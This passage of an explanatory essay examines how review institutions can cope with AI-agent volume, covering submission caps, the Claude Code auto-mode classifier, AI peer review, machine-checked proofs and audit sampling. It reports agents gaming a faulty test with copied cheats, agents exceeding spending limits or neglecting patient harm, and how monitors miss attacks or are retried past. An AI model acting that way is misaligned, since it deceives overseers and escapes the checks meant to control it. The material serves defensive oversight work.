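A cap on the number of items also gives people a reason to put more into each one. An author limited to two papers could use an agent to make both twice as long, so V would stay the same while L went up. Naito's Flow-by-Flow scheme is meant to limit the load itself without anyone having to judge whether a submission is good.

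It begins by counting things. For a patent application, these might be the claims (the numbered statements of what the patent would cover), the pages and the cited references. The institution divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field to get a ratio x, and calculates

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃,

where the weights w reflect how much each feature adds to review time. With all weights at one, an application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual claims but only a fifth of the usual pages and references scores 10, because ratios below one count as one. Without that rule it would score 0.4, and its author could hide a huge number of claims behind a short text.

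The score combines several features because people adapt to a limit on any one of them. After the European Patent Office introduced new fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept equally broad protection.

The institution also caps the hours that its reviewers work. Applications that score below a threshold, from people who have not used up their allowance, go straight into the queue. Anyone else has to wait in person at an office that checks their identity at the beginning and the end. The waiting time is

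T × k,

where T is a base time, such as two hours, and k is the score divided by the threshold, or one if that is larger. With a threshold of 4, the application that scored 8 would require four hours. Each wait admits one application, so nobody can clear a hundred at once.

If a person's time is worth $30 an hour, those four hours cost $120. That would deter someone who files many applications worth an average of $50 each. If each application were worth $10,000, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them. Wealthy applicants could pay other people to wait, but they would need more people for every extra application, whereas extra copies of an agent cost almost nothing.

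Naito's waiting room is meant to prove that a barrier can meet four requirements together: it does not judge content, does not use up reviewers' time, requires a verified person's time, and applies separately to each item. Naito does not recommend it as it stands, but suggests that journals and private platforms start with the less burdensome parts.

### What the simulated three years depend on

In Naito's simulation, the load exceeds capacity after a median of eight years under the full scheme, compared with five under stronger review alone. The median gain is three years. The simulation draws its parameters at random from assumed ranges, and nobody has tried the scheme.

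The scheme's success depends largely on how long the score keeps working. Naito assumes 5 to 50 years, but admits that applicants with AI might learn to get around it in one or two. If its effect disappears within about six years, the scheme lasts longer than stronger review alone in fewer than half of the simulated cases.

The simulation also generously assumes that the limit on submissions keeps total volume at or below twice its starting level. A cap per person cannot guarantee that, for the reasons above. In the first round under its limit, STOC's list is already 2.08 times as long as in earlier years. When Naito removes the ceiling on volume, the median gain falls to one year. The three-year figure therefore applies only where the number of senders stops growing or the institution is willing to cap total submissions.

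Even with the full scheme and the ceiling, half of the load exceeds capacity by the tenth year in the median case, compared with 82% without them. The institution would still have to delay or refuse that half.

### Newcomers, privacy and the right to be heard

Lamb's *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) shows how a maintainer who values newcomers can end up putting them last. He used to give them priority because the project needed more people to write code. Now he favours people who use the software, past contributors, changes that others have already approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. He admits that this makes it hard for anyone to build a record, but trusts that motivated people will manage.

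The rules of CVPR, a large computer vision conference, include a similar preference. Each author may submit up to 25 papers in 2027, but only one if neither they nor any co-author has had a paper accepted at a conference or journal that CVPR recognises. This is reasonable, because such a team adds to reviewers' work without adding anyone qualified to review. But the rule also makes an established co-author valuable, which favours newcomers who have contacts.

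Identity checks impose a similar but smaller burden. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, asks authors to register on the OpenReview site. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, warned that authors without an institution might wait a couple of weeks for approval. The wait is a minor nuisance for authors who hear of it early, but others could miss the deadline.

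Accepting unlimited submissions also harms some contributors. Lamb writes that new pull requests took so much of his time that long-standing contributors often waited weeks for a review. Naito adds that overloaded reviewers tend to rely on reputation and affiliation, so newcomers may do badly even without a formal limit. A guaranteed allowance, even of one paper, seems fairer than an informal order of priority under which some papers may never be reviewed, because people at least know what they are entitled to.

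Verified identity also creates records that somebody could misuse or leak. Naito would keep only a coded link between the identity check and the submission, delete it after any audits, and not share it with other institutions. A person banned from one journal can then go straight to the next. Preventing this would require a shared register of people and their penalties, which Naito rejects as surveillance. Software projects could lose more by verifying identity, because some people who report security flaws have good reasons to stay anonymous.

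Refusals are easier to appeal when the rule is based on a count. If a patent office miscounts an application's claims as 62, the applicant can show that there are 61. Someone whose work is refused because it "looks AI-generated" has no comparable proof, and answering a protest takes up time that the refusal was supposed to save the maintainer. Naito would also let people who cannot wait because of disability, distance or low income get hardship waivers from staff who do not review content.

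Courts have much less freedom than journals to limit submissions, because access to a court is a right. A court cannot tell someone with three genuine disputes to choose two. Naito would preserve the legal date of every filing, so that a delay could not make anyone miss a deadline, and exempt urgent cases from waiting. Courts already limit the length of some documents. California also requires people with a record of abusive lawsuits to get a judge's permission before they file another without a lawyer. This protects other litigants, but a judge has to consider each request, which takes some of the time the rule is meant to save.

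## Can AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs keep pace with AI agents?

An institution that cannot limit what people send can still automate some of the checking. An automatic reviewer checks each item from an agent first, then passes it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Its owner can run as many copies as the volume requires, so it need not fall behind. The protection it gives depends on how many harmful items it misses and how many harmless ones it escalates.

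### How auto mode checks an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of AI review. Its classifier, itself a language model, stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and undo them later. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, requests to websites and attempts to start more agents.

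It works in two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

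| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

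The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't, or the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker may have planted instructions. A separate program scans those files and pages and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

When one agent gives work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does can look authorised. The classifier therefore adds a check on the instruction when the first agent hands over the work, and another on what the second agent did before the results go back.

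After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the program stops, so it fails closed.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to beat the classifier, so 7% is not an estimate of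 the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents by hiding malicious instructions in material they read while working. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode can explain little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test gave clearer evidence for OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which reduced the success rate of attacks on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model from 19% to 6%.

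### What happens when agents do ten times as much?

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that the classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions, as it did in the experiment with paid testers, and has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, as it did in the March tests.

| Actions checked | Dangerous actions | Missed at 11% | Missed at 7% | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 11 | 7 | 4,000 |
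| 10 million | 1,000 | 110 | 70 | 40,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1,100 | 700 | 400,000 |

Like the fixed rules described earlier, the classifier can keep pace with the volume of agents' activity, but the harm grows with that volume. An improvement like the one after Apollo's test, from 12% to 7%, offsets a 71% rise in volume. If agents' activity doubled every year, that rise would take about nine months.

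False alarms can create a new backlog for human reviewers. If a person had to check every blocked action and took a minute over each, a million actions would create about 68 hours of work. The five reviewers in the earlier examples would need more than two days to get through it, and over three weeks for ten million actions. About 98% of the blocked actions would be harmless, and people are poor at spotting rare problems.

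Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning blocked actions to the agent. If false alarms rarely come three in a row, a person has to step in only once for every 20 of them, so 4,000 would cause at most about 200 interruptions. The drawback is that an agent can try again. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, three attempts would give a chance of

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%.

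This probably overstates the risk, because similar attempts tend to get the same answer and the agent has instructions not to work around a block. But a hijacked agent may ignore those instructions, so auto mode limits the number of blocks.

### Can AI judge whether research is any good?

Auto mode's classifier can compare a command with what the user asked for, but a referee or funder has to judge whether work is worthwhile, which AI models do much less reliably.

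*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, so the choices should have been relatively easy. Other researchers agreed with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

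Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different research questions. Skill at other work did little to predict the results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here.

The researchers' opinions counted as the correct answers, so a model would lose points for disagreeing with them even if it was right. People also needed time to reach their 77%. Before the discussions, and with less confident judgments included, their estimated agreement was 53%. A hurried human reviewer might therefore do no better than a model.

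AI reviewers of papers are also easy to influence. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A language model then rewrote each paper, without any new experiments, for about $0.25. The scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were to style, such as extra words of caution or emphasis, but some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support.

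A rise of 0.45 points would make no difference to most papers, but it could get a borderline one accepted. If every author paid for a rewrite, a conference relying on AI scores would have higher scores but no better papers. Models newer than the ones in this experiment may be harder to influence, but a conference would have to test that before relying on them.

Human review sets a low standard in some respects. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference which suggested that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. At AAAI 2026, another AI conference, people who compared AI reviews with human ones preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors, but thought they were more likely to contain technical errors and to exaggerate minor problems. A referee could use such a review as a list of points to check.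 Baumann and colleagues accept that AI may suit tasks whose results people can confirm quickly, such as finding invented references.

### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful items and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. In general, when each misses a share p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ at 0.5, both miss 5.5% of harmful items, so the second reviewer removes less than half of the misses instead of nine-tenths. With ρ at one, the second reviewer adds nothing.

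Language models learn from similar data, so they may well make similar mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. They argue that human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out because people have different backgrounds, but that averaging the scores of several models doesn't remove a weakness they share.

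The AI reviewers could also have agreed so often because they were all correct. The final decisions at ICLR are some evidence against this. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, but a higher average AI score only 71% of the time. This comparison favours the human reviewers, however, because the committee read their reviews before deciding, and most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews to average.

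A reviewer may share even more mistakes with the author if both are the same model, since it may misread the task in the same way or favour its own style. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI models did the rewriting, and scores rose more when OpenAI models also did the reviewing than when Claude did. Vercel, a web hosting company, offers an agent system called Foreman in which a different company's model reviews the code. This should help somewhat, but it is unlikely to solve the problem, because the rewrites raised Claude's scores too.

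People do not necessarily make independent mistakes either. Anthropic's testers stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, an even lower rate than for dangerous commands in general.

### Teams of agents that sort and repair

Some software projects use agents to gather evidence and write fixes as well as to review other people's work. Vercel's AI SDK, a free toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel responded with a separate agent for each task.

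In one case, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent labelled this a feature request, and another ran a small test that confirmed the feature did not exist. A third wrote the code and tried a live search with Wikipedia blocked, and a fourth rated the risks of the change. Lars Grammel then read the evidence and the code and merged the change. Each agent works in an isolated environment with only the passwords and keys it needs, because a stranger's bug report may contain malicious instructions.

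After about four weeks, agents were writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests the project merged each week. They also accounted for more than three-quarters of issue closures in July. Open issues fell 17%, from 1,022 to 844, by early August.

Phillips reports in *How we built a software factory* that the maintainers of Astro, a free program for building websites, cut its open issues from over 200 to about 30 over several months. One agent tries to reproduce a reported bug, a second looks for the cause, a third checks whether the behaviour is really a bug, and a fourth writes a fix. The maintainers keep the agents separate because a single agent tends to force a fix even when nothing is wrong. The person who reported the bug then tries the fix, and the system opens a pull request only if the fix works.

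This last step adds review capacity as reports increase, since every reporter is also a tester. But reporters can only tell whether their own problem has gone away. In one series of related bugs, Astro's agents kept changing the same line of code, each time fixing the reported bug and breaking something else. They stopped when the maintainers added a comment explaining what the line was for.

Both accounts come from companies that sell services for running agents, and neither includes the hours maintainers spent before and after. A project can also close issues without solving them. Still, the drops are large, and Astro's creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that for five years issues had normally come in faster than the team could handle them.

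A person still merges every change to the AI SDK, so human review still limits how many changes the project can accept. The agents' evidence reduces the time each change takes (L in the earlier formula) and lets the reviewer glance at a documentation fix but study a new public feature closely.

### Proofs that a small program can check

With a machine-checked proof, a reviewer doesn't have to trust the author or follow the argument. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. The author's agent then writes a proof that the program meets it, in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules and the last step is the required statement.

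Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are suited to writing proofs because it does no harm if they make things up, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Computers can check very long proofs too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read them. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it.

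With a machine-checked proof, the sender does the difficult work, and the institution needs computer time instead of an expert to check each item. Checking therefore no longer takes a lot of effort, which removes one of the four conditions for overwhelming reviewers, but only for whatever the proof covers.

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 free software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

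Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. These tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since an input of just 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴¹ values. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes.

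The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Eight days later, the security company Zellic published a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Experts guided the AI models that worked on it, so it does not yet show that agents could produce many such proofs on their own.

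### Is the proved statement the right one?

A proof checker can't check whether a specification expresses what anybody wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns zero would pass verification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

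They also measured how much "verified" meant in practice by reproducing an existing method in which a model writes code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They ran it on 164 programming problems, ten times each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any condition that the result had to meet, and only 1.9% tied such a condition to a separate specification. For most of the others, the verifier confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

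The method's instructions did not ask for such conditions, so the model had not cheated. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter system, which rejects any program whose proof does not refer to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the programs it accepted still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one likely cause, though faults in the tests or in the translation to another programming language could also explain some failures. If a specification is wrong, harm grows with volume, just as it does when a classifier misses things.

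Even a proof of the right statement covers only the part of the system it describes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a data-compression program with a proof in Lean. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors, according to an extract on jmason.ie (2026). The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

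The proofs for the 123 libraries likewise rule out crashes under the stated conditions, but a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers or send private data to a stranger. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

### What people still have to judge

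In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that Google's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the chip behaves. At 200 lines an hour, reading those lines would take 130 hours, while reading the proofs would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

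People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification. This matters because an agent that writes both the program and the specification may misunderstand the task the same way in both, and the proof will still pass. An agent might also prove something easier than what its user wanted. The blogger gasstationmanager (*Updates*, 2026) guards against this by keeping the statements to be proved in a separate folder and checking each proof against them with dedicated tools.

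Whether machine-checked proofs can keep pace with AI agents depends on how often people have to approve a new statement of what to prove. Suppose each approval takes ten hours. If 60 pull requests arrive in a day and each needs its own statement, reviewers have 600 hours of work, compared with 30 hours if they read the code at half an hour per pull request. But if a statement such as "no input can make the program crash" covers every later version, people approve it once and computers check each new proof. Proofs therefore suit lasting requirements better than a stream of new features that each need their own statement.

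Kleppmann's claim that AI can verify AI is right for properties that somebody has stated correctly. Grammel and Dodds respond that human accountability is the core of trust, and their team reviews every change before merging it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person who has approved a specification can be accountable for a program without reading its code, provided that the specification covers the ways the program could do serious harm.

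Auto mode gives people less reason to delegate review than machine-checked proofs do, because its classifier may be wrong and its user has no proof to check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The case for delegating is even weaker for research proposals, since nobody can write a specification of a good idea. If a funder let a model choose proposals, it would be accountable for decisions that nobody had examined and that a program couldn't prove right.

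## How should defenders use the human attention they have?

Even with admission limits and automatic checks, more items usually remain than people can read. A team with 30 reviewer hours a day and 1,000 agent actions to check could give each action 108 seconds, which is too little to understand most of them. The team would do better to read a few carefully, as long as it chooses them well.

### What a random sample can find

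Suppose 1% of items are faulty. The chance that n random items are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%.

If 1% of items are faulty, a team that checks 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of items hardly matters. A batch of 10,000 needs a sample of about 294, and a batch of ten million needs 299.

| Items in total | Chance that 299 checks find a fault, if 1% are faulty | Chance that they find it, if only one item is faulty |
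|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 10 million | 95% | 0.003% |

A flood of agent output can easily overwhelm a search for one rare item, but not an audit of the fault rate, which takes the same work at any volume.

Checking a fixed share of items doesn't solve this. A team that checks 5% of them has a 92% chance of catching at least one bad item if there are 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but only a 5% chance if there is just one. Its workload also grows with the number of items.

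Rarer faults need larger samples. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the sample size should be roughly three divided by the fault rate. Vets use the same arithmetic to look for disease. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a plan to test 3,000 of a country's deer and related animals over three years, which gives a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 0.1% of the population has it.

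That plan assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty item they read, which they don't. If they recognise 90%, they need to check 332 items instead of 299. If they recognise only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, they need to check about 2,200. Reviewers should therefore use the time that sampling saves to read each item properly.

An audit also stops very little harm by itself. If 1% of ten million items are faulty, a sample of 299 will find about three of the 100,000 faulty items. The audit is useful only if the team then acts on the rest, such as by pausing the agents or tightening an automatic check.

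### When faults come in groups

These figures hold however the faults are distributed, as long as reviewers draw each item separately and at random from the whole batch. Reviewers may not want to sample this way, because they often have to read an agent's earlier steps to understand one action and are then tempted to check several more actions by the same agent.

Suppose 100 agents each take 100 actions, and one agent gets everything wrong. A random sample of 299 actions will probably include some of its work. If reviewers instead check every action of three randomly chosen agents, they read 300 actions but have only a 3% chance of picking the faulty agent.

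Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ,

where b is the number of items taken from each group and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all the same). Dividing the sample size by D gives roughly the number of independent items it is worth. In *A large seroprevalence survey of brucellosis in cattle herds*, researchers in northern Nigeria needed 93 independent farms but planned to take about 13 from each local area. With ρ at 0.15, D was 2.8, and they had to sample 261 farms.

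If reviewers check ten actions from each of 30 agents and ρ is again 0.15, their 300 checks give about as much information as 128 independent ones. Their chance of finding at least one fault when 1% of actions are faulty falls from 95% to about 72%. If ρ is 1, it falls to 26%. Agents may well be more alike than neighbouring farms, because many are copies of the same model and they can learn bad habits from each other.

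### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents.

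When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could arise because certain problems make every agent in a network more likely to cheat. The team experiments are better evidence of copying because Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

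Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%. They were much less effective once the record showed a cheat as accepted. In a team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was marked as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

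The results varied a lot between tasks and models. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a wrong test, so we shouldn't expect the same 44% rate elsewhere.

### Sampling by group, task and origin

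Agents that share a record, a chat or a memory are like animals in a herd, because a fault in one can spread to the others. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that testing nine animals in each of 62 herds gives a 95% chance of detecting the virus if 5% of herds have it and 30% of the animals in those herds carry it.

With those rates, 1.5% of all animals are infected, and a random sample of 199 would be as effective as the 558 tests in the herds. But travelling to 199 herds costs more than travelling to 62. For agents, the equivalent of travelling is reading enough of a group's history to understand what it was doing. If that takes 15 minutes and each action then takes one minute, reviewing 199 random actions from different groups would take 53 hours, while reviewing nine actions from each of 62 groups would take 25. Sampling by group takes less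 time here whenever reading the background takes more than about 2.6 times as long as reading an action.

Reviewers should also sample each kind of task separately. If agents do 20 kinds of task equally often, a random sample of 299 contains about 15 of each. If 10% of the work of one kind is faulty, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of the faulty work is in the sample. Checking 29 of each kind, or 580 in all, would reduce that chance to 5%.

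Origin matters because one model may cheat where another reports the problem. A team that switches models or rewrites its agents' instructions should start a new sample, since the old fault rate may no longer apply. It should also repeat its audits often when agents read each other's work. In Vaid's networks, cheating almost tripled in three rounds, and agents might complete three rounds in an afternoon.

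When reviewers find a fault, they can check the other agents that saw it. At the rates in Vaid's networks, a cheating agent's six neighbours would include two or three other cheaters on average, compared with about 0.1 among six agents without a cheating neighbour. Reviewers should probably also remove the bad work from the shared record, though Vaid has not yet tested whether that helps.

### Which actions should people read first?

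Sampling is a poor defence against a rare disaster, so a team also needs triage. A simple way to rank actions is by the harm that a minute of review prevents:

p × H × d / t,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, H is the damage it would do after any repair, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, and t is the review time in minutes. Suppose a €50,000 payment has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and takes five minutes to check, while an edit to a draft has a 2% chance of being wrong, would cost €100 to repair and takes one minute. If reviewers notice half of all errors, checking the payment saves €5 a minute and checking the edit saves €1. The payment should come first even though the edit is 20 times as likely to be wrong.

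Nobody knows p or H exactly, but a rough ranking is often enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and having people review actions that are irreversible, have a large impact, reach outside the organisation, or are new or uncertain.

Irreversible actions may be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool uses by Anthropic customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each action on its own, without seeing what happened afterwards, and close to half of the actions were in software engineering, where earlier versions are often easy to restore. The share might be much higher at a bank or hospital.

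Triage works only if the team has time for everything at the top of the list. Analysts at the US vulnerability database often took more than a day on even their most urgent entries. The ranking can also be wrong, and an attacker may split a harmful task into steps that each look minor. Reviewers should therefore keep sampling actions that the rules classed as low-risk.

Defenders can often save time by reviewing an agent's plan and permissions before it starts. One decision about a plan can cover dozens of steps, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already set limits before giving an agent a task and then worked out the plan with it.

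An agent may not follow its plan, so permissions have to enforce it. If the plan is to edit three files, the agent should have access to only those three. The system should also recheck permissions at each important step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. During several days of negotiation, its owner cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent agrees to a price above the new limit because it checked its authority only at the start.

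Experienced users of Claude Code seem to stop approving every step. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for trouble rather than ignoring the agent, although the figures don't measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

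### Making late review safe

Reviewers can check an action after it happens if the organisation can still undo it. The table shows how much this varies.

| Action | Can the organisation undo it? | When should a person review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has saved versions | Yes | Afterwards, by sampling |
| Changing a live website | Usually, but some visitors will already have used it | Before all visitors get the change |
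| Deleting data | Only from a backup | Before, unless the backup is known to work |
| Placing an order with another company | Only if that company agrees | Before, or during a cooling-off period |
| Sending an email | No | Before |
| Releasing private data | No | Before |

A delay can move an action to a safer row. If a system holds outgoing email for an hour, a reviewer has an hour to cancel it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends clearance periods for deals between companies' agents for the same reason. But a delay helps only if someone checks the action in time, so the delay has to be longer than the usual wait for a review.

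In a trial environment, an agent works on a copy of the real system, and a person decides later whether to apply the result. Anthropic considers this kind of isolation safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability. A copy may also behave differently from the real system.

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users first. Suppose a change breaks the program for one user in 100, and the company has 100,000 users. If it releases the change to 1,000 of them, about ten will have trouble, and the company can withdraw the change before it breaks the program for the other 990. But if the fault affects one user in 10,000, the first stage has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

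Rollback returns a system to a saved state, for example by restoring a database that an agent deleted. It gets harder with time, because people and other agents build on the faulty work and lose their own changes in a rollback. It also cannot undo effects outside the system, such as strangers reading customer records that an agent posted online.

### When should agents stop?

Reversible actions become dangerous if too many pile up unreviewed. A team can work out a ceiling from its speed and the time it has to undo a mistake:

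ceiling = reviews per day × days in which the team can still undo the action.

If reviewers can check 30 changes a day and can undo a change within two days, no more than 60 changes should be waiting for review. At 60, the agents have to stop making such changes. The rule works best if they restart only when the queue has fallen well below that ceiling, say to 30, because otherwise they would stop and start all day. For actions that nobody can undo, the ceiling is zero unreviewed actions, which is the fail-closed rule.

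Reviewers can keep the queue short by reviewing carelessly, so the team needs a second trigger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers overrule the agents, and how many planted errors they catch. Planted errors are the most direct test because the team knows the right answers. They also make harmful items less rare, which may help reviewers notice real ones. But a small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

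Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Under the framework, they should be able to stop an agent, pause a whole process, withdraw the agent's access to tools and reverse its actions. A reviewer who can only click "approve" or "reject" has no good way to respond when they discover that an agent has been making the same mistake all week.

### Why one person should be in charge

Someone has to decide when to use those powers. If five reviewers share the responsibility, each may assume that another will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in witnesses to emergencies.

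It also seems to affect teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between them. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

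The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, but only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part without testing the whole program, and when they noticed patients at risk, they were less likely than a single agent to fix the problem.

On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The gap shrank to four points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause. But the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each program's score, which may have influenced its labels.

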